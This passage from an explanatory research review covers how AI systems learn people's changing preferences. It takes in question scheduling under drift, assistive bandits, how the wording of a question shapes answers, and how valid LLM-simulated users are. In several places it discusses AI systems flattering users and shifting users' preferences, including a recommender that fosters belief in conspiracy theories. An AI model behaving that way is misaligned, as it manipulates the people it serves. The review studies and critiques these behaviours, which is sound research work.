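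Cheng and colleagues propose that developers optimise for long-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction. A flattering reply could then be penalised if it damaged a friendship. But a longer horizon also gives the system more opportunity to influence users' preferences, and somebody has to decide which outcomes are good. A developer who rewards reconciliation, for example, has chosen a privileged reward, and some users may be right not to reconcile.

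They also suggest that regulators require behavioural audits before a model's release. An audit can measure how often a model endorses deception or harm without predicting how each user's preferences will change. It still needs a standard for excessive affirmation, and the Reddit community's verdicts reflect the norms of one population. Labelling advice as AI-generated looks less promising. In the second written-conflict experiment, people trusted the same reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it affected their judgement just as much.

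## Choosing what to ask, and when to ask again

Kate's preferences change, so her assistant has to repeat questions she has already answered to keep up with them. If her preferences were fixed, it could ask all its questions in the first week. Each question takes some of her time, and how the assistant asks can affect her answer.

### Why answers go stale

Let $x_t$ be the number of points by which Kate prefers coffee to tea at step $t$. Suppose $x_t$ follows a random walk whose steps have a variance of 0.1. When the assistant asks, her answer equals $x_t$ plus a random error with a variance of 1. Such an answer is more like a careful rating than a quick choice, since it contains as much information as four pairwise comparisons between drinks she likes equally.

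The variance of the learner's estimate, $V$, changes in two ways:

1. Each step adds 0.1, because the preference may have moved. If the assistant asks every $k$ steps, the variance just before a question is $V_{\text{before}} = V_{\text{after}} + 0.1k$.
2. Each answer adds 1 to the precision, which is the inverse of the variance. This gives $V_{\text{after}} = V_{\text{before}} / (V_{\text{before}} + 1)$.

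Without drift, only the second rule applies. If a learner starts with no information, its estimate has a variance of $1/n$ after $n$ answers, which is 0.1 after ten and 0.01 after a hundred. Old answers remain as informative as new ones, so the variance can shrink towards zero.

With drift, the variance settles where each answer removes exactly as much as the steps since the last one added. Combining the two rules gives

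$$V^2 + 0.1k\,V - 0.1k = 0, \qquad V = \frac{-0.1k + \sqrt{(0.1k)^2 + 0.4k}}{2}$$

where $V$ is the long-run variance after an answer. For a question at every step, this is $(-0.1 + \sqrt{0.41})/2$, or 0.27. For a question at every fifth step it is $(-0.5 + \sqrt{2.25})/2$, or 0.50, and the variance climbs back to 1.0 before the next question.

| Steps between questions | Variance after an answer | Variance just before the next | Average over all steps |
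|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 1.07 |

The figure of 0.27 is a floor. Even if Kate answers at every step for years, the estimate is never more precise than one from about four answers about a fixed preference. The learner reaches 0.29 after only six answers, and after that, further answers only offset the drift.

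Old answers lose their influence at a matching rate. If the learner asks a question at every step, an answer has about 4% of the newest answer's weight after ten more answers. *This Too Shall Pass* (2024), a paper on optimising quantities that vary over time, concludes that a learner should delete observations once they no longer matter for predictions, because every observation in such problems eventually becomes stale. Deleting or discounting old answers, as Son and colleagues do, limits the harm from those answers, but only a new answer lowers the uncertainty.

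### Schedules, corrections and events

Engineers face a similar problem when a remote sensor can send only occasional readings of a quantity that drifts randomly. One model of this drift is the Wiener process, a random walk in continuous time, here with a variance of 1 per unit of time. If the readings are exact and their timing does not depend on the quantity, the mean squared error of the estimate equals the age of the latest reading, according to *Sampling for Remote Estimation of the Wiener Process over an Unreliable Channel* (2023). At Kate's rate of drift, even a perfectly accurate answer would leave a variance of 1 after ten steps.

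Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu (2017) prove in *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel* that a sensor that can observe the quantity it measures should wait until a threshold is crossed before sending a reading, rather than follow a fixed schedule. If readings arrive without delay, then by a standard calculation this rule has a third of the average error of evenly spaced readings, for the same number of readings.

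The assistant can't apply the rule because it can't see how far Kate's preference has moved. But Kate notices when she gets the wrong drink. If correcting the assistant is easy, she can act as the sensor and speak up when the error is large enough to bother her. Her silence is then some evidence that the error is still small. That evidence is weaker if she is too polite or too busy to complain, so an occasional scheduled question is still useful.

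Life events are another reason to ask. A random walk spreads change evenly over time, but HorizonBench sometimes changes several preferences at once after a new experience. Suppose Kate's new job adds 2 to the variance of the estimate. The next question would then yield nearly four times as much information as a routine one. An assistant that hears about the job could ask about hot drinks that week without asking about films.

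How often the assistant should ask also depends on how much questions bother Kate. Suppose one question bothers her as much as one unit of variance does for one step. Asking every three steps then minimizes the total burden from questions and variance. If questions bother her five times as much, the best interval rises to eight steps. These rates are invented, and a real assistant would have to learn both how much questions bother Kate and how fast her preferences drift.

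### New comparisons

When a system can choose its questions, the usual method is to pick the one expected to reduce its uncertainty most. This expected reduction is the information gain:

$$I = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\big[H(w \mid \text{answer})\big]$$

where $w$ stands for the unknown preferences and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For one of Kate's ratings, the gain is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + V_{\text{before}})$. After a hundred answers about a fixed preference, one more would add only 0.007 bits. With drift, the same question adds 0.23 bits when the assistant asks at every step and 0.5 bits when it asks at every fifth. A learner that wrongly assumes fixed preferences would calculate the smaller figure and drop the question for good, so the method works for changing preferences only if the learner's model includes the change.

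In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) direct questions at the parts of a task that a person taught badly. In one example, someone shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee and keeps it away from a laptop, but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot detects this from the demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards its estimate for the person, and assumes an apple on the table is irrelevant. The information-gain rule then selects pairs of movements that differ in their distance from the person. The robot also tells the user which features it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on those.

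In simulation, resetting the estimates in this way beat standard question selection by up to 30.8%, and the gains were largest when there were few questions. In a study with real users, the reset and the explanation each improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it more. The method assumes fixed preferences, but a learner could do a similar reset after a life event, discarding only its estimates of the preferences the event is likely to affect.

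Choosing questions by how informative they should be can work less well than choosing them at random if preferences change midway. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons and changed their priorities once, after 10, 20 or 30 of them. Some began to rely on a single feature, some went from one feature to many, and some adopted entirely new priorities. With five features, a method based on information gain adapted well to the change, and after a complete switch in priorities it overtook random questions within about 20 comparisons. With ten features and a later change, it often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse.

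Carefully chosen questions depend on earlier answers, so a method that relies on outdated answers also chooses its next questions badly. But every learner in these simulations gave old and new answers equal weight. This may explain some of the failure, and a learner that gave old answers less weight might have recovered faster.

Information-based selection kept its advantage when random error affected the final choice, but lost nearly all of it when the simulated person's priorities varied from one question to the next.

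Choosing some of what a system shows at random can help it detect changes in a user's preferences. If Kate's assistant offers only tea and coffee, it won't learn that she has started to like cocoa. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that summarises reviews and learns from feedback which aspects a user cares about. When a simulated user's interest moved from one aspect to another, the system's estimates lagged behind. A version that selected its material partly at random recovered better than one that used a standard ranking rule.

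### Repeated comparisons, reasons and endorsement

Repeating an old question is the simplest way to check for change, and the best questions to repeat are often those with a clear answer. Suppose Kate used to prefer tea to coffee by one point and now picks coffee. That choice is 2.7 times as likely if she now prefers coffee by one point as if her preference has stayed the same. If she used to prefer tea by three points, the ratio for an equally strong reversal is 20, so a single answer is good evidence of change. Questions chosen to be informative tend to compare options that a person values almost equally, and people often contradict themselves on these without having changed. Clear questions, however, miss small changes.

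Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating a small subset of questions is a practical check even for large datasets. Researchers can repeat a question later, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask a different question about the same value. None of these checks would reveal that two people understand a word differently. For example, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who takes it to mean comforting can each answer consistently.

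Repeated choices can show that something changed without showing why. In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions to rank the patients' features by importance and describe how they had decided. They asked only at the end, so the descriptions can't be compared with earlier ones. Also asking for reasons at the start would have made it easier to tell a change of mind from tiredness, though people can sincerely give reasons for choices they never made.

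In a question about endorsement, the system asks whether the person wants it to follow the change in their preferences. Kate's assistant might say that she has chosen coffee five times in a row and ask whether to make it her usual drink. If she answered "Only while I'm on early shifts", the assistant would learn more than it would from another five choices.

Kangasrääsiö, Chen and colleagues built an interface for this kind of review in *Interactive Modeling of Concept Drift and Errors in Relevance Feedback* (2016). It displayed a timeline of the feedback someone had given during a search and suggested which items probably needed correcting. In simulations, a few corrections made the system perform nearly as well as one with information about which feedback was accurate. In a user study, the interface made it easier for people to notice and correct their mistakes.

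A fresh answer is more informative if people give it before they see their earlier ones, as with the old statements in PRISM-X. Their endorsement of a change is also weak evidence when the system caused the change, since the altered Bob approved of the conspiracy theories too.

| Question | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new comparison | Preferences the system has not yet learned | Depends on earlier answers still being valid | Low |
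| A repeated comparison | That an answer has changed | Can't separate error from change in one attempt | Low, but tedious |
| "Why did you choose this?" | Causes, and other preferences likely to move | People can invent reasons | High |
| "Should I follow this change?" | How long the change will last and where it applies | Invites agreement | Moderate, if rare |

These burdens add up, and tired people give worse answers. In the random-walk example, asking at every step instead of every second step lowers the average variance from 0.41 to 0.27. If the extra questions doubled the error variance of Kate's answers, the average variance would be 0.40, so she would be answering twice as often for almost no improvement. Averaging also can't remove consistent bias caused by fatigue.

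Short comparisons therefore suit everyday use, and the system can save questions about reasons and endorsement for when several answers suggest that a person's preferences have changed. A system that helps allocate kidneys should ask why someone's answers changed before it treats the change as a new moral view.

### People who are still learning what they like

Kate can answer questions about drinks she knows, but her choices are less reliable evidence about drinks she has hardly tried. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study how a robot could help someone in this position. In a multi-armed bandit, a person repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards they don't know. The assistive version adds a robot, and each round has three steps:

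1. The person requests an option, based on the rewards they have experienced so far.
2. The robot sees the request and selects an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person receives the selected option and experiences its reward. The robot never sees the reward.

The average rewards stay the same, but the person's requests change as they learn what they enjoy. The robot has to infer what they enjoy from requests they make before they know it themselves.

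If the person already knows the best option and requests it more often than any other, the robot can simply choose the most frequent request. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected total loss from its mistakes is then finite, however long it continues. They also prove that the same strategy can fail permanently when the person is still learning.

Suppose Kate knows that tea satisfies her half the time. Coffee would satisfy her 70% of the time, but she has never tried it. Her first cup of coffee has a 30% chance of disappointing her. If it does, and she always requests the drink with the better record so far, she goes back to tea. Once tea is her most frequent request, the assistant brings only tea, so she never has a second coffee that might change her mind. From then on, she gets an average of 0.2 fewer satisfying drinks per round than she would with coffee. More data makes the problem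 worse, since every request for tea looks like further evidence that she prefers it.

The error is hard to correct because a learner's early mistake determines what she tries next, and so what she can learn. By contrast, the occasional mistakes of someone who already knows her preferences are random and average out over time.

The main positive result is that a robot can help a person without ever seeing the rewards, as long as the person requests the option with the highest average reward to date more often than any other. The robot makes sure that the person keeps trying every option, at a decreasing rate, and otherwise selects the person's most frequent request. The average loss per round then falls to zero.

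Chan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people choosing among four options for 50 rounds. The table shows how much total reward a trained robot added compared with leaving the person alone.

| How the simulated person learned | Robot trained for that way of learning | Robot assumed the person already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picked the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stayed after a success, switched after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
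| Picked options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favoured options that might still prove good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Followed a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, the robot that treated early choices as settled preferences did worse than no robot. In another test, the researchers inferred the rewards from only five choices. For three of the five kinds of learner, assuming that the person already knew the rewards made the estimate worse than the initial guess made before any choices.

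The largest gain went to people who stayed with an option after a success and switched after a failure. This is a poor strategy for someone acting alone, because they keep abandoning good options after a single bad result, but it lets the robot infer exactly how the last round went from what they choose next. This suggests asking Kate how she liked the drink she just had, as well as which one she wants next. Her opinion of the last drink is direct evidence of her enjoyment, while her next request also depends on what she has yet to discover.

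In a variant where the robot could either choose first or let the person choose, the trained robot first tried out the options on the person's behalf, then watched their choices, and finally settled on the best option. The first phase appeared only when the robot's training allowed for learning. A drinks assistant could do the same by offering Kate several cups of each drink before reading much into her requests. But the assistant would then decide what she gets to know, which would give it influence over her tastes.

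All of this evidence comes from simulated people following simple rules. The results also depended on which rule the robot assumed, so an assistant built on a wrong theory of how Kate learns could do harm. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) models somewhat more realistic people, who avoid variable rewards. Such a person might refuse coffee because its quality varies, even if she enjoys it more than the alternative on average.

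### How the question changes the answer

A system also needs a rule that connects what people value with the answers they give. Researchers usually try to improve this rule, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make people's answers fit it.

Participants learned the scoring of a simple delivery game, in which a vehicle crosses a grid to reach a goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. The researchers considered two rules for how people might choose between the paths. Both use the Bradley-Terry formula but score a path differently:

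$$\text{partial return} = \sum_t r_t, \qquad \text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Partial return is the sum of the points $r_t$ that the vehicle collects on the path. Regret is the sum of how far each move falls short of the best one. Each shortfall is $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$, where $V^*(s_t)$ is the highest total still achievable from a position and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the highest total achievable if the vehicle makes the chosen move. A path that collects a coin while driving away from the goal can look good by partial return but bad by regret.

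Three experiments tested different ways of moving people's answers towards each rule.

In the first experiment, the screen showed one group the partial return of each path and another group the regret. The groups had 39 and 43 people, and a control group of 42 saw neither figure. Both groups' answers fitted the displayed measure significantly better than the control group's did, although nobody told them to use it. This method isn't practical because calculating these figures requires the reward that the system is trying to learn.

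In the second experiment, people learned to calculate either partial return or regret, with ten people in each group. Both groups' answers moved towards the rule they had learned. In a follow-up, people judged paths in an unfamiliar game after the same training. Training in partial return still had an effect, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and the people trained in it reported more trouble focusing. The control group's answers also already fitted the regret rule fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

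The third experiment changed only the question, with nine people in each group. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" produced no significant shift towards regret. A follow-up with random teleportation in the game asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers intended this wording to make people consider where each path might lead, but it significantly moved answers only towards regret.

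The last two experiments were small, and the statistical tests compared individual answers. Each person gave up to 50 answers, so a few unusual participants could have had a large effect on the results.

Wording can also affect ratings when nobody intends it to. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests to an AI system are, and compared ratings of requests that they judged to have the same meaning. One person gave 100 points to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 such comparisons, although the comparisons came from only three pairs of requests.

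The display may have a similar effect. de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, asked 31 people which of two robot movements they preferred. Everyone judged the same 25 pairs in virtual reality, in a first-person video and in a video from above, which gave 2,325 answers. Between any two displays, people gave the same answer 67–69% of the time.

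De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the interface. The agreement rate alone can't establish this, because nobody judged a pair twice in the same display. In the study of chatbot responses described earlier, people agreed with themselves 68% of the time after three days, with no change of format. The pattern in the disagreements is better evidence. People tended to favour shorter, straighter routes on flat screens, and routes that kept the robot farther from the person in virtual reality. The researchers did not test these differences for significance, but a robot trained on the virtual-reality answers kept a slightly larger distance than one trained on answers from the view from above (1.33 metres against 1.20).

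These effects can mislead a system that tracks change. If Kate's assistant replaces typed questions with spoken ones in March, her answers may shift at the same time, and the learner could wrongly attribute the shift to a change in her preferences. A developer who has to change the format could ask some questions in both formats for a while to measure the difference.

### Better measurement, or preferences made to fit?

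Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present their interventions as better measurement, arguing that the interventions change how people express a preference but leave the underlying reward function alone. There is a good case for this. "Which path do you prefer?" could refer to the result or to the quality of the decisions. In the researchers' lottery example, winning is better than losing, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision. People who know which of the two to judge can give more useful answers, just as a clear definition improves a survey. Virtual reality may help in a similar way. It shows distances more as people would experience them beside a real robot, and de Heuvel and colleagues' participants felt more confident in their judgements when using it.

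The opposing view is that a system can also fit its data better by teaching people to ignore whatever its model leaves out. If Kate learned to judge drinks by caffeine content alone, her answers would become easy to predict, but the assistant would learn nothing about flavour. The explanations in Merker and colleagues' method pose a milder version of this risk. After asking someone to focus on certain features, the robot interprets the answer as if they had ignored all the others, so it draws the wrong conclusion if they hadn't.

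The delivery game can't settle the dispute because the researchers gave participants the scoring to apply, which deliberately kept the underlying reward fixed. Kate has no scoring given to her, and if she forms her preference while answering, training her to answer differently may change the preference itself. Even in the game, answers that fit the intended rule more closely did not always produce better reward functions. People trained in partial return gave answers that matched that rule more closely, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in recovering rewards from partial returns.

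A fairer test would use choices that people make after the training, without prompts or displayed scores. If answers given after training predict what Kate later orders and enjoys better than answers given without it, the training has improved the measurement. If they predict only her answers to similar questions, she has mainly learned to answer in the system's terms. If her everyday choices also move towards the rule and stay there, the training has changed her preferences.

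## What simulated users can and cannot show

Testing whether an assistant keeps track of Kate's changing preferences could take a year, and the researchers would still have to infer what she wanted on any given day. A simulated user can answer a year's questions in minutes, and its designer can look up its preferences. The conclusions researchers can draw from such a test depend on how the program chooses its answers and how closely those answers resemble a real person's.

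### Three kinds of simulated user

The simplest kind is a known reward function with errors added. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around simulated teachers of this kind, who compare short clips of a robot's behaviour. Each teacher works from the reward that a programmer wrote for the task, and prefers clip 1 to clip 0 with probability

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^0_t\big)}$$

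where $r^i_t$ is the reward that clip $i$ earns at step $t$, and $H$ is the number of steps in a clip. This is the Bradley-Terry model with two extra settings. With $\beta = 0$ the teacher flips a coin, and with a very large $\beta$ it always picks the better clip. A $\gamma$ below 1 gives the end of the clip more weight, as a forgetful viewer might. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.

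| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more reward |
| Stochastic | Picks according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer when neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the two rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

Each of the other five teachers differs from the oracle in one respect, so a researcher can see how each kind of error affects learning. The two learning algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake-prone teachers. On a harder task with a four-legged robot, teachers that skipped questions or declared ties were more useful than the oracle.

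The second kind of simulated user is a trained reward model. Son and colleagues switched between two reward models to simulate a sudden change in preferences in their tests of discounting. Because a reward model learns from human choices, it can capture preferences that nobody could write down as explicit rules. But developers usually train it on many people's pooled answers, so it represents an average rater who may not resemble any of them.

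The third kind is a language model playing a person whose profile the researcher writes into the prompt. It can hold a conversation, give reasons and answer questions the researcher did not foresee. But the researcher knows only the preferences in the profile, and the model supplies the rest.

### The case for using them

The main problem in evaluating a preference learner is that nobody can see a real person's reward function. A simulated user solves this problem because its reward function is known. Lee and colleagues can therefore score a trained robot using its simulated teacher's true reward function. A researcher testing a tracking method can also make simulated Kate switch from tea to coffee at step 81, then rerun the test with the switch at step 51, changing nothing else.

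Researchers can also run a simulated user twice from the same starting state, once with the assistant and once without it. The difference between the two runs is the assistant's influence on that user, which nobody can measure directly in a real person.

Simulation is also cheap. Kirk and colleagues paid the participants in PRISM-X £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes, which comes to about £5,500 for 530 people. A developer comparing twenty versions of a method could not afford to repeat that for each one. Some tests would also be wrong to run on people. For example, testing whether a recommender learns to turn its users into conspiracy theorists could harm real users.

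These are strong reasons to begin with simulation, but they don't show whether the results carry over to people. This problem is most serious for simulated users with a known reward. *Decomposition and Foresight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on learning from comparisons has relied mostly on simulated teachers, but the real problems it is meant to solve do not come with a simulated teacher.

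### The same experiment with people and with GPT-4o

PRISM-X directly tests the third kind of simulated user. Kirk and colleagues ran an experiment with 530 returning PRISM participants from 52 countries, then repeated it with GPT-4o playing each participant.

The participants compared the four models described earlier: the released Llama model, the version fine-tuned on pooled ratings, the personalised fine-tuned version, and the prompted model with a personal profile. They did this four times, once each on a topic of their choice, a topic that mattered to them, a controversial topic, and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they wrote one opening message, saw all four replies without knowing which model wrote which, and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes. Finally, they ranked the models, rated them out of 100, and said how much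 they would pay per week for each. This produced 8,473 conversations.

People picked the personalised fine-tuned model's opening reply 31.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the model fine-tuned on pooled ratings, 22.0% for the released model and 17.7% for the prompted model. The models ranked in the same order after the full conversations. The personalised model scored 5.8 points above the released model but only 1.5 points above the pooled model, so personalisation added little.

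For the simulation, GPT-4o received each participant's PRISM profile, which included their demographics, their statement about how an AI system should behave, and their description of their own values. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the real participant's four conversations. In the other, it ranked the models after holding its own conversations.

Both versions recovered the overall order of the models well. Kirk and colleagues fitted a Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings, to the human rankings and to the simulated ones. The fitted scores correlated at 0.99 when GPT-4o judged the human conversations and 0.98 when it held its own conversations. With only four models, though, a correlation this high is still compatible with an important error. The version that reached 0.99 put the pooled model ahead of the personalised one, and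 so was wrong about whether personal data helps. The difference between these two models in the human data was small enough that a modest error could reverse it.

Individual rankings were a different matter. Four models form six pairs, and Kendall's $\tau$ measures how many of those pairs two rankings put in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{6}$$

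$\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for random ones. To estimate a ceiling for $\tau$, Kirk and colleagues turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the person gave directly. The third column in the table converts $\tau$ into the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, assuming no ties.

| Comparison with the person's ranking | Average $\tau$ | Pairs in the same order | Favourite model identified |
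|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o judging the person's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o judging its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |

When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it identified people's favourite model in about a third of trials, which is about as often as always guessing the personalised model would have.

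A simulation can get the totals right even when it mispredicts individuals, because individual errors cancel out over 1,855 trials. That may be good enough for a developer choosing which of several models to release to everyone, but not for testing whether an assistant has learned what Kate likes. It is even less suited to testing whether the assistant has detected that she changed her mind.

Some of the errors came from the order of presentation. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the models in every trial, so each position should have held the favourite 25% of the time. When people did the ranking, each position held the favourite in between 23.2% and 28.6% of trials. When GPT-4o judged the human conversations, it ranked the first model best in 33.8% of trials and the last in 15.0%. When it judged its own conversations, it did so in 44.9% and 7.2%. Shuffling keeps this bias from favouring any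 model in the totals, but the bias still adds random error to each individual ranking.

### What the ceiling measures

The 0.57 measures agreement between rankings and ratings that participants gave within minutes of each other, in the same trial and about the same conversations, so it is not a standard for how stable people's preferences are over weeks. Participants could remember their first answer when giving the second, which would raise agreement, but the two formats also differ, which would lower it.

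A ceiling measured over days would probably be lower. In the small retest described earlier, ten people comparing chatbot responses repeated their own answers on 68% of comparisons after three days. If the ceiling here were also 68%, GPT-4o's 61% would be 11 of a possible 18 points above chance, instead of 11 of 29. The two studies used different questions, so this calculation only illustrates how much the assessment of a simulator depends on the time between the human answers.

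The profiles were also two years old when GPT-4o used them to predict what people would prefer. Most participants still endorsed what they had written in 2023, but nearly half edited it when they had the chance. Part of the gap between GPT-4o and the human ceiling may therefore come from people who had changed, or from details the profiles never contained. The experiment can't separate these causes from poor simulation by the model.

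Measures of people's own preferences also differed on which model was best. Ratings and willingness to pay picked the same favourite in 72.3% of cases. Stated preferences matched behaviour, measured by which model a participant spoke to first and how much they wrote to it, in only about 30–39% of cases. With four models, unrelated measures would agree about 25% of the time. Even a simulated user that matched people's rankings perfectly would therefore poorly predict which assistant they would spend time with. Behaviour isn't necessarily the better measure, since people may write more to a model because it misunderstood them.

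### How simulated users converse

When GPT-4o simulated real people, its conversations clustered around well-worn debates such as remote work and universal basic income, whereas the people themselves raised abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and events that happened after GPT-4o's training data ended. The simulated users also resembled one another far more than the real people did, most of all when they talked about their emotional wellbeing.

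Simulated users also wrote differently from people. On a ten-point scale of natural writing, where informality, short fragments and imperfect grammar scored higher, people's messages averaged 7.3 and simulated ones 2.3. Simulated users routinely agreed with the assistant and praised it, while people almost never flattered it. For people, 90% of sycophancy scores were the lowest possible.

The most important difference for research on influence is how the two sides affected each other. Kirk and colleagues scored every message and used a regression to predict each side's score from the score of the other side's previous message. Each coefficient is the predicted increase in a message's score when the other side's previous message scored one point higher.

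| Effect | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Model's sycophancy on the user's next message | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| User's sycophancy on the model's next message | +0.151 | −0.084 |
| Model's relationship-seeking on the user's next message | +0.074 | −0.016 (not significant) |
| User's relationship-seeking on the model's next message | +0.139 | −0.084 |

In human conversations, flattery on either side was followed by a little more on the other. With simulated users, the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so. Simulated users also sought a relationship from the start and kept doing so however the model behaved. A researcher who used them to test whether a warm assistant gradually draws people in would see almost no effect, because their warmth depended on their own earlier messages and not on the model's. These regressions describe patterns and don't prove what caused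 them, but a simulation of influence would need to reproduce at least the direction of the patterns in human conversations.

### When the results change with real people

Other comparisons show the same mixture of broad agreement and misleading detail. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) taught a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. One set of labels came from an oracle like B-Pref's, and the other from the majority vote of 50 people on each pair of clips. The table gives the robot's reward as a share of what it earned when trained on the true reward.

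| Task | People, up to the last labels | Oracle, up to the last labels | People, afterwards | Oracle, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

If the experiment had stopped before the last round of labels, the oracle would have looked like a good substitute for people. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggle to guide a robot once its behaviour is close to the target. Another possible reason for the difference is that the final score uses the same reward function that produced the oracle's labels, whereas people worked from a written description. In the researchers' example of "walking" learned from human labels, both of the robot's feet left the ground at once, so it was running. The crowd may have taught the robot something slightly different from what the programmer had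 in mind.

However, after the first round of labels, when the robot's movements were nearly random, it learned more from people than from the oracle on all three tasks. People often declared a tie between two bad clips, while the oracle always picked a winner. This fits the finding in B-Pref that a teacher who declares ties can be more useful than a perfect one. So a method that fails with a simulated teacher may still work with people.

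Majority votes of 50 people largely average away each person's inconsistency, so they are weak evidence about learning from one person. Gröner and Chiou (2026) studied individuals in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. An assistant summarised articles, and a user edited each summary to suit an audience such as children or busy managers. One method showed the assistant the last five edits as examples, and another kept a written list of inferred preferences and updated it after each edit. After a single round with GPT-4o as the user, both methods produced summaries that needed less editing than those of an assistant that inferred nothing, but neither method improved further.

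With people, summaries based on examples did not improve between the first round and the last, but those based on the written list did, among the eight people who used it. Gröner and Chiou hesitate to credit the method, because all eight seemed to have edited mostly by cutting sentences rather than rewriting, and there were signs of fatigue. The evidence is also limited because they kept 30 of the 76 people they recruited, excluding those who rushed or left the first summary unchanged. Their comparisons also differed. In the simulation they compared the methods with the baseline, but with people they compared early rounds with late ones. The difference in edits is clearer. For the children's audience, GPT-4o's revised summaries averaged 157 tokens (words or pieces of words), while people's averaged 88.

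A method's advantage with simulated users can also shrink with real people without disappearing. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, trained a small language model on more than a million synthetic preferences so that it could adapt to a new user from a few labelled comparisons. They report that its responses beat those of unpersonalised models 87% of the time with synthetic users and 70% with real ones. Both figures are averages over different comparisons, and the closest match is the general question-answering task with the original model as the opponent. On that task, the method won 82.6% of comparisons with simulated users and 68.2% with 50 real people. Its lead on the Bradley-Terry scale fell from about 1.6 points to 0.8. A version that first guesses a description of the user won 90.3% with simulated users, and its gap between simulated and real users is wider.

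The synthetic users were also unusually decisive. When a profile didn't settle which response its owner would prefer, Singh and colleagues had a language model pick one and add a detail to the profile that justified the choice. This lowered the average entropy of the answers from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. For a single question, that is like giving the less usual answer 3% of the time instead of 34%. Real people in the larger kidney study gave theirs 6–20% of the time on average. Singh and colleagues had good reason to do this, since contradictory labels are hard to learn from, and the method did transfer to people. But a learner trained only on such users might treat one contradictory answer as a sign that the person's preferences have changed.

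Simulated groups can prefer different designs from real groups. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used language models to repeat 29 tests that organisations had run on their own designs with 2,073 participants. GPT-4.1 and the real participants agreed on the most popular design in 53% of tasks. The simulated votes were also spread more evenly, which made people look less decided than they were. The researchers belong to a company that sells a platform for testing designs on real people, which gives them an interest in the result.

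### When a test repeats the method's assumptions

In several of these simulations, the simulated user and the learning method rest on the same assumptions. The validation is therefore circular, because a successful test is partly a result of that overlap.

The stochastic teacher in B-Pref chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, and the algorithms learn by fitting the same formula. If real people choose in some other way, tests with this teacher can't reveal that. B-Pref's other teachers help because they break the formula in known ways. Sharing a formula doesn't guarantee success, though, since both algorithms often did badly with the stochastic teacher.

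The standard of success can also be circular. Metcalf and colleagues scored robots with the same reward function that had labelled their clips. In the writing study, GPT-4o both produced the summaries and played the user who judged them. Its ordinary summaries needed little editing for chief executives, perhaps because the model wrote and judged them by the same standard of executive style.

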